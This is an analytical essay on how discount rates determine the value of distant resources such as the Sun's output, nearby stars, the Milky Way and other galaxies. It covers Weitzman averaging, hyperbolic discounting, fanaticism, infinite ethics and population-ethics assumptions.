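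In *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, Moorhouse (2026) interviewed Binder about the series. According to a note accompanying a repost of the interview, Binder's analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible but provide very little evidence about how likely it is. This seems fair, since the input-output tables support growth rates well above 20% for a fully automated economy on Earth, while the chance of full automation and the growth rate in space remain uncertain.

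### Why growth at historical rates cannot last

Exponential growth quickly uses up even a very large stock of resources. Elvis and Milligan (2019), in *How much of the Solar System should we leave as Wilderness?*, calculate this for iron. One eighth of the iron in the asteroid belt is over a million times Earth's known reserves. A millionfold increase takes about 20 doublings, and at 3.5% growth each doubling takes 20 years, so industry could reach that scale of use in 400 years. The remaining seven eighths would last only three more doublings, or 60 years.

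Mining farther from the Sun adds little time before resources run out. A stock k times as large postpones exhaustion by (ln k)/g years, whatever the size of the original stock. The Kuiper Belt beyond Neptune may hold ten times the resources of the asteroid belt, which adds about 60 years. The Oort cloud of comets, much farther away, adds about 80. Recycling would delay all these dates, since the calculation counts only newly mined material.

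Elvis and Milligan conclude that humanity should leave seven eighths of the solar system alone while growth remains exponential, because people tend to notice a limit only in the last three doublings. For a welfare-maximizer with a 1% discount rate, stopping 3.5% growth at an eighth of the limit loses 77% of the value of the period after growth stops. At a 3% discount rate the loss is only 26%, because that period starts sooner if growth stops early, and an earlier start matters more at a higher discount rate.

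Growth could last longer if limited by energy rather than iron, but not by much on a historical scale. According to Rice University's *Global energy demand hits record high, raising new questions for energy policy*, the world's energy use has grown sixfold since the first edition of the Energy Institute's review, while the economy has grown fourteenfold. The 2026 review is the 75th annual edition, so energy use has grown by about 2.4% a year and the economy by about 3.6%. If energy use kept growing at 2.4%, humanity would need the Sun's entire output in about 1,270 years. An agent with a 2% discount rate would value the level period after that at about 200 status quo streams.

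Other stars could not sustain this growth for long. Two thousand years from now, 2.4% growth would require the output of more than 50 million Suns. Only about 40 million stars lie within 2,000 light-years, the farthest that ships leaving today could travel by then even at the speed of light, and most of those stars are much dimmer than the Sun. After 10,000 years, energy use would be 10¹⁰⁵ times what it is now, whereas the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms.

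The economy has grown faster than energy use because people get more value from each unit of energy. In principle, this value could keep rising after the energy supply stopped growing. It has historically risen about 1.1% a year, but sustaining that rate for 10,000 years would mean getting 10⁵⁰ times as much value from every joule. Unless unknown physics removes these limits, exponential growth at anything like historical rates must end within a few thousand years, and faster growth would end sooner. Once exponential growth ends, expansion through space could increase resources no faster than the cube of time.

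## Which discount rates make which resources negligible

Suppose that resources N times as large as today's become available t years from now and last forever. Under the linear welfare assumption they yield N units of welfare a year, with a discounted value of N·e^(−δt)/δ. The status quo stream is worth 1/δ. The two are equal when N·e^(−δt) = 1, so the break-even discount rate is

δ* = ln(N)/t

An agent values the later resources less than the status quo stream if its discount rate is above δ*, and more if its rate is below δ*.

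The formula also gives g, the average rate at which resources grow between now and year t, so the two streams are again equal when δ equals g. *Technical Annexes Green Book Discount Rate Review*, a 2026 report to the British Treasury, defines the average growth rate of consumption the same way, as (1/t)ln(c_t/c₀).

| Resources | N | ln N | Years from now | Break-even rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
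| The Sun's full output | 2 × 10¹³ | 30.6 | 50 | 61% |
| | | | 100 | 31% |
| | | | 1,000 | 3.1% |
| Stars within 100 light-years | 2 × 10¹⁷ | 39.8 | 200 (ships at 50% of light speed) | 20% |
| | | | 1,000 (10%) | 4.0% |
| The Milky Way | 2 × 10²⁴ | 56.0 | 75,000 (near light speed) | 0.075% |
| | | | 750,000 (10%) | 0.0075% |
| The affectable universe | 2 × 10³³ | 76.7 | 10 billion (near light speed) | 0.00000077%, or 7.7 × 10⁻⁹ |

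N is the power of each source divided by the 1.9 × 10¹³ watts that humanity uses now. For the Sun, ln N is 30.6, and dividing that by 50 years gives 0.61 per year. The Sun's three dates are roughly when industry would reach the Sun's power if it doubled every year, grew by 30% a year or grew by 3% a year. The powers of the Milky Way and the affectable universe, 4 × 10³⁷ and 4 × 10⁴⁶ watts, come from Ord.

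The other rows assume that ships leave today and that all the resources become usable at once, when the ships reach the farthest star. The last row counts too much, because ships at light speed would reach only about 9% of the affectable universe in 10 billion years. Correcting for that lowers the break-even rate only to 7.4 × 10⁻⁹. Counting half the galaxies after 30 billion years, the time Ord gives for reaching them, lowers it to 2.5 × 10⁻⁹.

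### Why delay matters more than size

The break-even rate is the logarithm of the resources' size, N, divided by the delay. If the Sun's output arrives in 200 years instead of 100, the rate halves, from 31% to 15%. Keeping it at 31% would require squaring N, which would take the output of 20 trillion Suns. Even a 1% longer delay takes 36% more resources to offset.

Errors in N therefore matter little. Using Ord's estimate of 12 trillion watts for humanity's present power, instead of 19 trillion, raises the 100-year rate for the Sun by only half a percentage point. Capturing a third of the Sun's output instead of all of it lowers that rate by about one point. The stars within 100 light-years are mostly dimmer than the Sun, but counting each as 0.4 Suns lowers their 1,000-year rate only from 4.0% to 3.9%.

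The Milky Way supplies 100 billion times as much power as the Sun, and the affectable universe supplies a billion times as much as the Milky Way. These steps add 25 and 21 to ln N, while the delay rises from 100 years to 75,000 and then to 10 billion. At a discount rate of 1%, the Milky Way would have to supply 10³²⁶ times the power humanity uses now to match the status quo stream. No discovery about the number or brightness of its stars could make up that difference.

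The value of later resources, measured in status quo streams, is e^((δ* − δ)t), so a long delay also makes the threshold very sharp. Raising the discount rate by one percentage point divides the value by 2.7 at 100 years and by 22,000 at 1,000 years. In 2026 the British Treasury announced that it would cut its main rate for appraising public spending from 3.5% to 3%, WDEZ reported. That rate discounts goods rather than welfare, and the Treasury does not apply it over such long periods. But if an agent discounted welfare at those rates, the cut would raise the value of the Sun's output in 1,000 years from about 1% of the status quo stream to nearly twice the stream.

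A resource that falls below break-even can still be worth pursuing, because most projects cost far less than the whole status quo stream. The blog Reflective Disequilibrium (2018) compares what a probe could collect at another star with the energy needed to send it. Sending the probe takes about a millionth of the sunlight that reaches the Earth's surface in a year, or roughly 1% of humanity's annual energy use. The post concludes that a probe at 10% of light speed would easily recoup this energy at current market rates, but that at 1% of light speed or less, low discount rates or fast construction would be important.

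At 1% of light speed, a probe takes 425 years to reach the nearest star. If it takes another 40 years to build a Dyson swarm there with an output equal to the Sun's, then at a discount rate of 7% the swarm is worth about 15% of the status quo stream, which is still over 200 times the energy the probe requires. At 10%, the swarm is worth less than a thousandth of that energy.

### Negligible beside the present or beside nearer resources

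An agent may value a distant resource far above the status quo stream and still have almost no reason to think about it, because something nearer is worth so much more. To compare a resource N₁ that arrives at t₁ with a larger one, N₂, that arrives later, at t₂, set N₁e^(−δt₁) equal to N₂e^(−δt₂). They are worth the same when

δ = ln(N₂/N₁)/(t₂ − t₁)

Today's resources no longer appear in the formula. The Milky Way's output is about 100 billion times the Sun's, a ratio whose natural logarithm is 25.4. If the Sun's output arrives in 100 years and the Milky Way's in 75,000, their present values are equal at a discount rate of 0.034% per year. The galaxies of the affectable universe together emit about a billion times as much light as ours. Dividing the logarithm of that ratio, 20.7, by 10 billion years gives a rate of about 2 × 10⁻⁹ per year.

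| Resource | Worth less than the status quo stream above | Worth less than the nearer resource above |
|---|---|---|
| The Milky Way, near light speed | 0.075% | 0.034% (compared with the Sun) |
| Other galaxies, near light speed | 8 × 10⁻⁹ | 2 × 10⁻⁹ (compared with the Milky Way) |

At discount rates between the two in each row, the resource is valuable but hardly affects the total. At a rate of 0.05%, for example, the Milky Way is worth about 110 million status quo streams, but the Sun's output in 100 years is worth over 170,000 times as much. An agent with this rate would accept the Galaxy as a gift but would not risk even a thousandth of the Sun's output for it.

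At a constant discount rate, the relative value of benefits at two dates depends only on the gap between them, however distant both are. A 2012 post on Reflective Disequilibrium illustrates this with rabbits frozen aboard a spacecraft that will never return. At a 3% discount rate, their happy lives are worth over a thousand times as much if they wake in a million years as if they wake 230 years later. The post calls this preference absurd and says that real people don't share it. That is a good objection to a constant rate as a description of how people care about the future, but it doesn't affect what follows for an agent that does discount at a constant rate.

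The 0.034% figure applies to the Galaxy as a whole and is not a threshold for interstellar travel. If ships travel at a tenth of light speed, the other stars together outweigh the Sun at any discount rate below 3.9%, because the nearest ones can be reached so early.

What becomes negligible is the outer part of the sphere. For ships at speed v, the share of the other stars' value that lies beyond a distance L is

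e^(−x)(1 + x + x²/2), where x = δL/v

This falls to 1% at x = 8.4. For ships at a tenth of light speed, 99% of the value lies within 84 light-years at a discount rate of 1%, and within 168 light-years at 0.5%. About 45,000 stars lie within 168 light-years. An agent with a 0.5% discount rate would lose about 1% of the value of interstellar expansion by ignoring the remaining hundred billion or more stars in the Galaxy.

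### Waiting for a colder universe

The largest proposed gain from patience comes from delaying computation until the universe is colder. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, suggest that advanced civilizations may be dormant while they wait for it to cool, and offer this as a possible reason why astronomers see no aliens. They call the idea the aestivation hypothesis, after the sleep of some animals through hot summers.

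The argument relies on Landauer's limit, the minimum energy released as heat when one bit of information is erased. This minimum is kT ln 2, where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. A computer can avoid most erasures by running reversibly, but it still has to erase bits to correct errors. At half the temperature, the same energy is enough for twice as many erasures. The cosmic background radiation is now at about 3 kelvin and cools as space expands. After about 1.4 × 10¹² years it will reach a minimum of roughly 3 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvin, set by faint radiation from the cosmic horizon.

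Waiting until then would multiply the possible computation by 10³⁰. Earth's mass, converted to energy at that time, could power more computation than the whole observable universe could if converted today. Without discounting, a civilization would therefore gain far more by waiting than by reaching other galaxies.

The break-even rate is

ln(10³⁰)/(1.4 × 10¹²) = 69.1/(1.4 × 10¹²) ≈ 5 × 10⁻¹¹ a year

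At that rate, the weight on future welfare takes 14 billion years to halve, about the present age of the universe. Any higher rate cancels the gain from waiting. At 0.1% a year, waiting 69,000 years reduces that weight by a factor of 10³⁰, while the universe cools by about 0.0005%.

A shorter wait hardly raises the break-even rate. Sandberg and colleagues mention an earlier starting point, about 270 billion years from now, when the temperature reaches 10⁻⁸ kelvin and quantum effects begin to cause more errors than heat does. The break-even rate for that date is about 7 × 10⁻¹¹. The rates are close because the gain from cooling is nearly exponential. Distances in space will double every 12 billion years and the temperature will halve in the same time, so the gain grows at a rate of about 6 × 10⁻¹¹ a year.

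Even these rates are too high, since they would be right only if the computation happened as soon as the wait ended. A computer that works quickly heats itself up and loses the benefit of the cold. In the version that Sandberg and colleagues consider more realistic, a civilization the size of a galactic supercluster runs on 10¹⁰ watts, about as much as a large power plant, for 5.7 × 10⁴⁴ years. Less than one part in 10³⁴ of its computation would take place in the first 20 billion years.

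Sandberg and colleagues expect mature civilizations to discount very little, partly because such civilizations will have removed most dangers. A constant hazard rate would have to be below about one in 20 billion a year for waiting to be worthwhile. They argue that a civilization could achieve this by slowly adding backup copies, which can give it a lasting chance of survival. They add that a sleeping civilization would not experience the wait, but this helps only if δ applies to experienced time rather than calendar years.

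The gain may not exist. Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, object that a computer doesn't have to dump its disorder into the background radiation. Any two bodies at different temperatures can drive an engine that moves disorder from the computer's memory into the colder body. This uses up negentropy, the amount by which a system's disorder falls short of its maximum. One bit of negentropy erases one bit of error at any background temperature. Today's universe is full of hot and cold matter that could be used this way, and using it now doesn't reduce later computation.

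Bennett and colleagues conclude that waiting helps only after a civilization controls all the matter it can reach and has used up every temperature difference within it. If they are right, the gain from waiting today is a factor of 1, whose logarithm is zero, so no positive discount rate could justify the wait. Their objection seems strong, because it follows from ordinary thermodynamics and the original argument includes no reason why the background must absorb the disorder. Ord adds that hardware might not work reliably at such temperatures. Even if the full gain is real, every positive rate that economists use outweighs it.

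### What the usual rates leave standing

The table uses rates of pure time preference from the economists' debate, plus 5% and 7% as severe tests. Each entry is a multiple or fraction of the status quo stream.

| δ per year | Sun's output after 100 years | Sun's output after 1,000 years | Stars within 100 light-years after 1,000 years | Milky Way after 75,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.075% (median philosopher) | 19 trillion | 9.4 trillion | 9 × 10¹⁶ | 0.8 |
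| 0.1% (Stern Review) | 18 trillion | 7.4 trillion | 7 × 10¹⁶ | 1 in 180 million |
| 0.5% (median economist) | 12 trillion | 130 billion | 1.3 × 10¹⁵ | 1 in 3 × 10¹³⁸ |
| 1% (DICE working paper) | 7.4 trillion | 910 million | 9 trillion | 1 in 10³⁰¹ |
| 5% | 130 billion | 1 in 260 million | 1 in 27,000 | 1 in 10¹⁶⁰⁴ |
| 7% | 18 billion | 1 in 10¹⁷ | 1 in 10¹³ | 1 in 10²²⁵⁶ |

At all of these rates, the Sun's output in 100 years is worth billions or trillions of status quo streams. At rates of 1% or less, the output of the Sun and nearby stars also retains a great deal of value a thousand years out. At 5%, the Sun's output has to arrive within about 610 years to match the status quo stream, and at 7% within about 440. Other galaxies are negligible at every rate in the table.

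By coincidence, the median philosopher's rate falls almost exactly at the break-even point for the Milky Way. At such distances, agreeing on a "low" rate does little to settle whether resources are negligible, because raising the rate from 0.075% to the Stern Review's 0.1% divides the Galaxy's value by 140 million.

In an example from Beard and Kaczmarek, losing 0.01% of welfare 100,000 years from now could, without discounting, be as bad as losing half of today's. At a discount rate of 0.1%, the later loss would count for less than one part in 10⁴³ of the earlier one. They argue that a time preference greatly weakens the duty to make the distant future slightly better, but weakens the duty to ensure that humanity has a future much less. The first column of the table supports the second half of that claim, if rapid industrial growth is possible.

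Official guidance mostly stops short of these periods. Freeman and Groom (2026), in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, advised the British Treasury to set no standard discount rate beyond about 125 years and to analyze welfare effects directly instead. Only the Sun's first two dates in the break-even table fall within that limit. The technical annexes also derive the discount rate on goods only for projects that are small compared with the economy, which excludes a Dyson swarm.

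Freeman and Groom keep δ at 0.5% but list both 0 and 0.5% as plausible values. Choosing between them only modestly changes the value of a dam or a railway. But for the Milky Way in 75,000 years, a δ of 0 counts the full 2 × 10²⁴ times today's yearly welfare, while a δ of 0.5% reduces it to practically nothing.

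## Uncertain discount rates and uncertain limits to growth

If someone thinks δ is equally likely to be 0 or 0.5%, averaging the two discount factors leaves the Milky Way in 75,000 years with about half of its enormous undiscounted value. Discounting at the midpoint rate of 0.25% instead makes it practically worthless.

### Averaging weights instead of rates

Weitzman (1998), in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, argued that the factors are the right thing to average. If the rate is rⱼ with probability pⱼ, the expected weight on a benefit at time t is

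A(t) = Σ pⱼe^(−rⱼt)

The rate at which this weight falls is

R(t) = Σ wⱼrⱼ, where wⱼ = pⱼe^(−rⱼt)/A(t)

At t = 0, R is the ordinary average of the rates. Later, the terms with high rates shrink fastest, so the lowest rate gets more and more weight in the average. Weitzman proved that R(t) approaches the lowest rate with a probability above zero, however small that probability is.

Suppose an agent is 99% confident that δ is 2% and gives a 1% chance to 0.01%.

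| Years from now | Weight at 2% for certain | Average weight | Implied yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 7.4 | 1 in 6.9 | 1.9% |
| 231 | 1 in 101 | 1 in 51 | 1.0% |
| 500 | 1 in 22,000 | 1 in 105 | 0.019% |
| 1,000 | 1 in 490 million | 1 in 111 | 0.010% |

Uncertainty about δ has little effect over the first century. After 500 years, the agent discounts almost as if δ were 0.01%, except that everything counts for a hundredth as much as it would if δ were known to be 0.01%.

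With cubic growth the total is 6/δ⁴, so the expected total is

0.99 × 6/(0.02)⁴ + 0.01 × 6/(0.0001)⁴ ≈ 3.7 × 10⁷ + 6 × 10¹⁴

The 0.01% rate, which has a 1% chance of being correct, supplies about 16 million times as much value as the 2% rate, which has a 99% chance. For ships travelling at a tenth of light speed, the thinness of the Galaxy's disc reduces this ratio to about 6 million, which doesn't change the conclusion. The same agent should value the Milky Way in 75,000 years at about 7 × 10²⁰ status quo streams. If the rate were certain to be 2%, it would be worth 10⁻⁶²⁷ of a stream. Other galaxies remain negligible because even a 0.01% rate is thousands of times too high for them to matter.

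Governments have used this reasoning on a smaller scale. In *Declining Discount Rates*, Cropper, Freeman and colleagues (2014) report that Britain and France have adopted discount rates that decline over time, and trace such rates to Weitzman's averaging. How far the rate declines depends on the kind of uncertainty. Masoliver and colleagues model interest rates that fluctuate around a fixed average, and find that in the nine most stable countries these fluctuations lower the long-run rate only from 2.7% to about 2.1%. The drastic effect in the table requires some chance that the rate is very low and stays low.

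### Whether views about δ can be averaged

Weitzman's uncertainty is mostly about facts that determine future returns, such as technological progress and the amount of capital, though his list of unknowns also includes pure time preference. The argument works well for hazard rates, which are also facts. If the two rates in the example were hazard rates, a civilization that survived for 231 years would have good evidence that it was in the safer world, and its credence in the low hazard would have risen from 1% to 50%. Tarsney makes this point about r, the yearly rate of events that cancel a project's benefit. The declining rate then reflects what the agent expects to learn from surviving.

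If the discount rate is a preference, the agent has nothing comparable to learn. An agent whose δ is 2% has no reason to average it with 0.01% because somebody else prefers that rate. A government might still average its citizens' rates on their behalf. Anchugina, Ryan and Slinko (2017), in *Hyperbolic Discounting of the Far-Distant Future*, note that a utilitarian planner who adds up the discounted welfare of people with different rates gets the same averaged weights. But adding up welfare this way is a moral choice. Brody and Hughston (2018), in *Social Discounting and the Long Rate of Interest*, doubt that averaging alone can justify a low long-run rate, and think society eventually has to decide that it wants one.

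The reply is that people can be unsure which δ is morally right, just as they can be unsure about a fact. If they maximize expected value across moral views, the view with the largest stakes dominates. Tarsney describes this result for moral theories in general and adds that philosophers dispute whether maximizing expected value is the right response to moral uncertainty.

The example also depends on its choice of unit, because it gives a unit of welfare today the same value under both views. If it instead gave a unit of welfare in year 1,000 the same value under both, a unit today would be worth 490 million under the 2% view and 1.1 under the 0.01% view, and the impatient view would dominate the average. A similar reversal for interest rates is called the Weitzman–Gollier puzzle. Anchugina and colleagues say a later paper by Gollier and Weitzman resolved it, but that resolution concerns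 returns on capital, which cannot determine how to compare value across two moral views. Using today's welfare as the unit is natural, because the two views then agree about ordinary choices between people alive now. It is still an extra assumption, and for pure time preference the whole result depends on it.

### Hyperbolic discounting

An agent can also have a declining rate without being uncertain about anything. Hyperbolic discounting gives welfare t years from now the weight

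(1 + kt)^(−b)

where k and b are positive constants. The yearly rate starts at bk and falls toward b/t. Cubic growth has a rate of 3/t, which falls in the same way, so b determines which effect wins.

For large t, discounted welfare is proportional to t^(3−b). Its sum up to year T grows without limit as T^(4−b) if b is below 4, and as ln T if b is exactly 4. Only if b exceeds 4 is the total finite:

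∫t³(1 + kt)^(−b)dt = 6/[k⁴(b − 1)(b − 2)(b − 3)(b − 4)]

With b = 5 and k = 0.4%, the discount rate starts at 2%, and the total value is 26 times what a constant 2% rate would give. Half the value arrives by about year 1,300 instead of year 184, and 99% arrives after about 99,000 years instead of 500. The simplest hyperbolic form, 1/(1 + kt), makes even the status quo stream infinitely valuable. Cubic growth cannot continue forever, so the actual totals are finite, but when b is 4 or less, they are finite only because growth ends.

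Hyperbolic weights and Weitzman's averaging are closely related. Brody and Hughston show that if credence over constant rates follows a gamma distribution, a bell-like curve with a long right tail, the average weight is exactly (1 + kt)^(−b). The mean rate is bk, and near zero the density of credence is proportional to δ^(b−1). The condition that b exceed 4 therefore limits how much credence an agent can give to rates near zero. With a mean of 2% and b = 4, the agent gives only a 1 in 18,000 chance that δ is below 0.1%, yet the expected value of endless cubic growth is infinite. *Additive Damages, Fat-Tailed Climate Dynamics, and Discounting* similarly reports that a tiny probability of time preference close to zero can make expected discounted damages from climate change approach infinity.

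Anchugina and colleagues find that uncertainty matters less to an agent that already discounts hyperbolically. If b is 1 and k is uncertain, the long-run k is the harmonic mean of the possible values rather than the lowest of them. For example, if k has a 99% chance of being 2% and a 1% chance of being 0.01%, the long-run k is about 0.67%.

Hyperbolic discounting leads to inconsistent plans. Brody and Hughston prove that if weights depend only on the delay and never lead to reversals, they must satisfy f(t + x) = f(t)f(x), and the only declining continuous solution is exponential. Consider the agent with b = 5 and k = 0.4%, choosing between 100 units of welfare in year 1,000 and 120 in year 1,020. Today the extra twenty years reduce the weight by only 8%, so it plans to wait for the 120. In year 1,000 the same twenty years reduce the weight by 32%, so it takes the 100. Such an agent could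 repeatedly plan a long period of saving for expansion and then abandon the plan when the time came to save.

PhilGoetz called hyperbolic discounting irrational for this reason, and said adopting any such alternative would need a lot of justification. Commenters answered that the proof covers only weights that move forward with the agent. If the agent always counts t from one fixed year, its weights can have any shape without causing reversals. But it is hard to justify why that year should still have a special status for an agent deciding thousands of years later.

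### Tarsney's result with uncertainty included

In Tarsney's model, pandemic research beats a public health program only if r is below 0.000135 a year. That threshold assumes that every other parameter has a single known value. Tarsney then considers the case where the favorable assumptions are merely possible. He proposes minimum credences that he thinks anyone should accept: one in a thousand that settlement ever happens, one in a thousand that r is at most 10⁻⁶, one in a hundred that ships travel at 80% of light speed or more, and one in a million that each star supports as much welfare as a Dyson swarm could. The remaining probability goes to much less favorable values, including an r of 0.001.

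| Favorable assumptions included | Joint probability | Value of the research, as a multiple of the health program |
|---|---|---|
| Settlement only | 1 in 1,000 | 0.000012 |
| Settlement, fast ships | 1 in 100,000 | 0.000014 |
| Settlement, low r | 1 in a million | 47 |
| Settlement, Dyson swarms | 1 in a billion | 1,100 |
| Settlement, low r, Dyson swarms | 1 in a trillion | 160 billion |

Adding fast ships to the last row changes almost nothing. A low r matters far more because the value of cubic growth rises with the fourth power of 1/r. Even a small credence in a low r therefore makes the research the better choice. One reviewer of the paper suggested probabilities as low as 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ for Dyson swarms and fast ships. Tarsney calls that overconfident but admits the choice of probability is partly subjective. It does seem overconfident, since neither technology requires new physics.

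This rescue mostly fails for an agent that discounts welfare, because it discounts at δ + r, which can't fall below δ however low r is. At a δ of 1%, counted from today, the research is worth about 5,000 times as much as the health program if Dyson swarms are certain, but only five millionths as much if their chance is one in a billion. The agent would choose the research only if it gave Dyson swarms at least a 1 in 5,000 chance.

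Even without discounting, the research comes out ahead only because of tiny probabilities, which worries Tarsney. It has a 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ chance of making any difference to survival. Multiplying that by the one-in-a-trillion probability in the last row gives 2 × 10⁻²⁶, and nearly all of the 160 billion comes from that chance. Philosophers call the willingness to make large sacrifices for such small chances "fanaticism".

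Tarsney suggests measuring the problem by cutting off the best and worst outcomes of each option, up to some probability, and finding the smallest cut that changes the decision. On his cautious figures, a cut of around 10⁻¹⁸ or less might change it. Someone who believes that $1 million buys a 10⁻⁷ reduction in risk, and that the other favorable assumptions are each more likely than not, might need a cut of 10⁻⁸ or more. The case is borderline under Tarsney's own theory of when agents may ignore small probabilities.

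### A small chance of endless growth

Exponential discounting is one way to keep the value of an endless future finite, though Tarsney and Wilkinson (2023), in *Longtermism in an Infinite World*, note that it also weakens the case for longtermism, the view that effects on the far future mostly determine what people ought to do. It may not even keep the value finite. Bostrom (2011), in *Infinite Ethics*, observes that for any discount factor, some possible worlds have values that grow faster than the factor shrinks. If resources might grow forever at a rate g above δ, with probability q, the expected value includes

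q × ∫e^((g−δ)t)dt

which is infinite for every q above zero. Bostrom says that ruling this out would require an infinite discount rate beyond some distance, creating an "ethics-free zone". Carl Shulman raised the same possibility in reply to PhilGoetz, who added it to the post as an exception: a loophole in physics might allow exponential expansion through space, into additional universes or "downward in size".

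Even a very unlikely period of growth can matter as much as the status quo, and the growth doesn't have to be endless. With 3% growth, a δ of 1% and a probability of one in 10²⁰, the chance of growth that lasts for 2,300 years and then stops is already worth as much as the status quo stream. By the end of that period, the civilization would be using as much power as 5 × 10¹⁶ Suns emit, though light leaving today would have reached only some tens of millions of stars.

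That comparison shows how strongly the speed of light counts against the scenario. *On infinite ethics* concludes that, according to current science, the speed of light and entropy keep the effects of anyone's actions finite. Getting around these limits would take something like baby universes with infinite space-times, or computers that can perform infinitely many operations.

These limits make q very small, but the argument only requires it to be above zero. Bostrom thinks a reasonable agent has to allow some chance that relativity or present cosmology is wrong. A commenter on PhilGoetz's post asked whether anyone was even 99% confident that faster-than-light travel is impossible. Most physicists would surely be well over 99% confident, but nobody can justify exactly 100%.

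For the expected value to still be finite, the probability that growth continues past N times today's resources must fall faster than N^(−(1−δ/g)). With 3% growth and a 1% discount rate, the exponent is −2/3, so the probability must fall more than a hundredfold for each thousandfold increase in N. This is easy to believe if known physics sets the limits. It is much harder to defend if known physics is wrong, because someone who has already rejected the speed of light as a limit has little reason to think a limit of 10⁶⁰ is vastly less likely than one of 10³⁰.

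Infinite expected values aren't a useful guide to action either. An action with a one in a million chance of causing endless growth and another with a one in 10³⁰ chance both have infinite expected value, so they rank equally. If endless growth in suffering is also possible, the expected value is undefined. And an agent whose resources always grow faster than it discounts can always do better by postponing consumption another year, so it has no best plan.

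Bostrom considers a rule that avoids the tie by maximizing the probability of an infinite good minus the probability of an infinite bad. This rule would accept a disaster that destroyed a million human species in return for a tiny increase in the probability of an infinite good. Bostrom also points out that strange infinite possibilities would have to balance exactly to cancel out, and that any hunch could upset that balance.

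### What bounded utility does to the argument

The argument assumes that value has no upper limit, which Shulman rejects. In the reply to PhilGoetz, Shulman reports not caring "additively and unboundedly" about happy people in distant galaxies, whether they live five years from now or a billion, and regards time discounting as a poor way to represent that limited concern. On this view, the chance of endless growth has positive but limited value.

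If total value cannot exceed B status quo streams, a probability q of any outcome, however large, adds at most qB. With B at 10¹⁵, a one in 10²⁰ chance of endless growth is worth at most a hundred-thousandth of a stream, while the Sun's output in 100 years, worth 7.4 trillion streams at a δ of 1%, could keep nearly all its value. With B at a million, the Sun's output could be worth no more than a million streams. A bound can therefore make the chance of endless growth negligible and still leave the Sun's output with most of its value, but this depends heavily on the size of the bound, and Shulman gives no figure for it.

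Bostrom also points out that if the universe already contains infinitely many happy and unhappy people, a bounded measure of its total value is finite, but no action can change it. Applying the bound to the difference an action makes, instead of to the whole universe, would avoid this problem.

An agent could instead keep value unbounded and ignore tiny probabilities. Bostrom objects that any threshold low enough to include nuclear accidents also includes infinite values, because an infinite universe is more likely than a meltdown at any particular reactor. This is a good objection when the question is whether the universe is infinite, but it is weaker here, because the chance that a particular action causes endless growth is far smaller than the chance that the universe is infinite. A threshold of one in a billion might well exclude the chance of causing endless growth. It would also exclude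 Tarsney's example of pandemic research, which has a probability of 2 × 10⁻¹⁴, unless the agent applied the threshold to the combined effect of many such grants.

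## If welfare does not rise in step with resources or calendar time

Nearly all the large numbers so far depend on assuming that welfare rises linearly with resources and that discounting follows calendar time. Dropping either assumption changes the numbers, in some cases by a factor of billions.

### More lives or richer lives

Let R be a civilization's total resources, c the resources that each life uses, and u(c) the welfare of one such life. The civilization can support R/c lives, so its total welfare is

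(R/c) × u(c)

A total utilitarian, who wants the largest sum of welfare, picks the c that maximizes u(c)/c. This c doesn't depend on R, so with twice the resources the utilitarian creates twice as many lives, each with the same c. Total welfare is therefore exactly linear in resources. Sandberg and colleagues describe the same strategy as producing the greatest number of maximally happy minds, with some trade-off between number and happiness.

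If the population is fixed, extra resources can only make the same people richer, and the shape of u matters a great deal. A common choice is logarithmic welfare:

u(c) = 1 + ln c

Here c is 1 today, so welfare is also 1. Each doubling of resources adds about 0.69 to welfare. Logarithmic welfare is the case η = 1 in the Ramsey rule, the median economist's choice. On this curve, 2 × 10¹³ times as much power makes a fixed population only 32 times as well off. But u(c)/c is highest at c = 1, so the utilitarian, if free to choose the population, would create 2 × 10¹³ times as many people at today's standard of living.

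Now let resources grow at a rate g for T years and then stay level. Yearly welfare for the fixed population is 1 + gt during the growth and 1 + gT afterward. The growth in year s adds a permanent stream of g units a year, worth (g/δ)e^(−δs) today. Adding these up from year 0 to year T gives (g/δ²)(1 − e^(−δT)). With the status quo stream included, the total is

1 + (g/δ)(1 − e^(−δT))

times the status quo stream. At 30% growth, industry reaches the Sun's full output in 102 years. That is worth 20 status quo streams at a discount rate of 1% and 7 at 5%, compared with trillions and billions under the linear assumption.

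Some welfare curves have a ceiling. Beard and Kaczmarek describe the one in Ramsey's theory of saving: people save less and less as they get richer, until more goods would add nothing to their happiness, a state Ramsey called "bliss". Any η above 1 implies a ceiling too, though people only approach it. With the η of 1.5 in DICE, and the same slope as the logarithmic curve at today's consumption, the curve is

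u(c) = 3 − 2/√c

A fixed population can then never be more than three times as well off as today. The value of growing to the Sun's output is almost exactly 1 + g/(δ + g/2).

| δ per year | Linear (population grows with resources) | Logarithmic, fixed population | Ceiling of 3, fixed population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 18 trillion | 30 | 3.0 |
| 1% | 7.2 trillion | 20 | 2.9 |
| 5% | 120 billion | 7.0 | 2.5 |
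| 20% | 27,000 | 2.5 | 1.9 |

All entries are in status quo streams, for 30% growth. The linear column counts only the period after growth ends.

The logarithmic figures depend on how poor a person can be before life stops being worth living. The curve above puts that point at 37% of today's resources per person. If it is really 10%, today's lives are further above zero welfare, each doubling of resources per person adds a smaller proportion to welfare, and the entry for 1% falls from 20 to about 9. A total utilitarian using this second curve would prefer a larger, poorer population, each living on 27% of today's resources per person, with total welfare about 1.6 times the linear figure. Many people would find that conclusion repugnant, but total welfare would still be linear in resources.

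### Whether new lives count

Linearity requires that the agent value creating lives as well as be able to create them. Beard and Kaczmarek discuss the view that making people happy is morally good, while creating additional happy people is morally neutral. Under the strictest version, people who don't exist yet count for nothing. They suggest that someone who holds this version should discount at the background rate of human mortality, which was about 0.8% a year in 2021.

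A rate of 0.8% a year is too low for this purpose because it would leave 45% of the weight after a century, when nearly everyone now alive will be dead unless medicine improves enormously. A population without births grows older, so it dies faster than one with births. Even at 0.8%, with logarithmic welfare and no other discounting, growth to the Sun's output is worth only about 22 status quo streams.

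Less strict views preserve most of the linear value. Beard and Kaczmarek take a case from the economist Partha Dasgupta in which either a dying person lives for 50 more happy years or a new person comes into existence and has 50 equally happy years. Many people think saving the living person matters more. But even if an agent gives new lives only a thousandth of the usual weight, the Sun's output is still worth about 120 million status quo streams at a 5% discount rate. The result is the same if new lives have full weight but receive only a thousandth of the resources.

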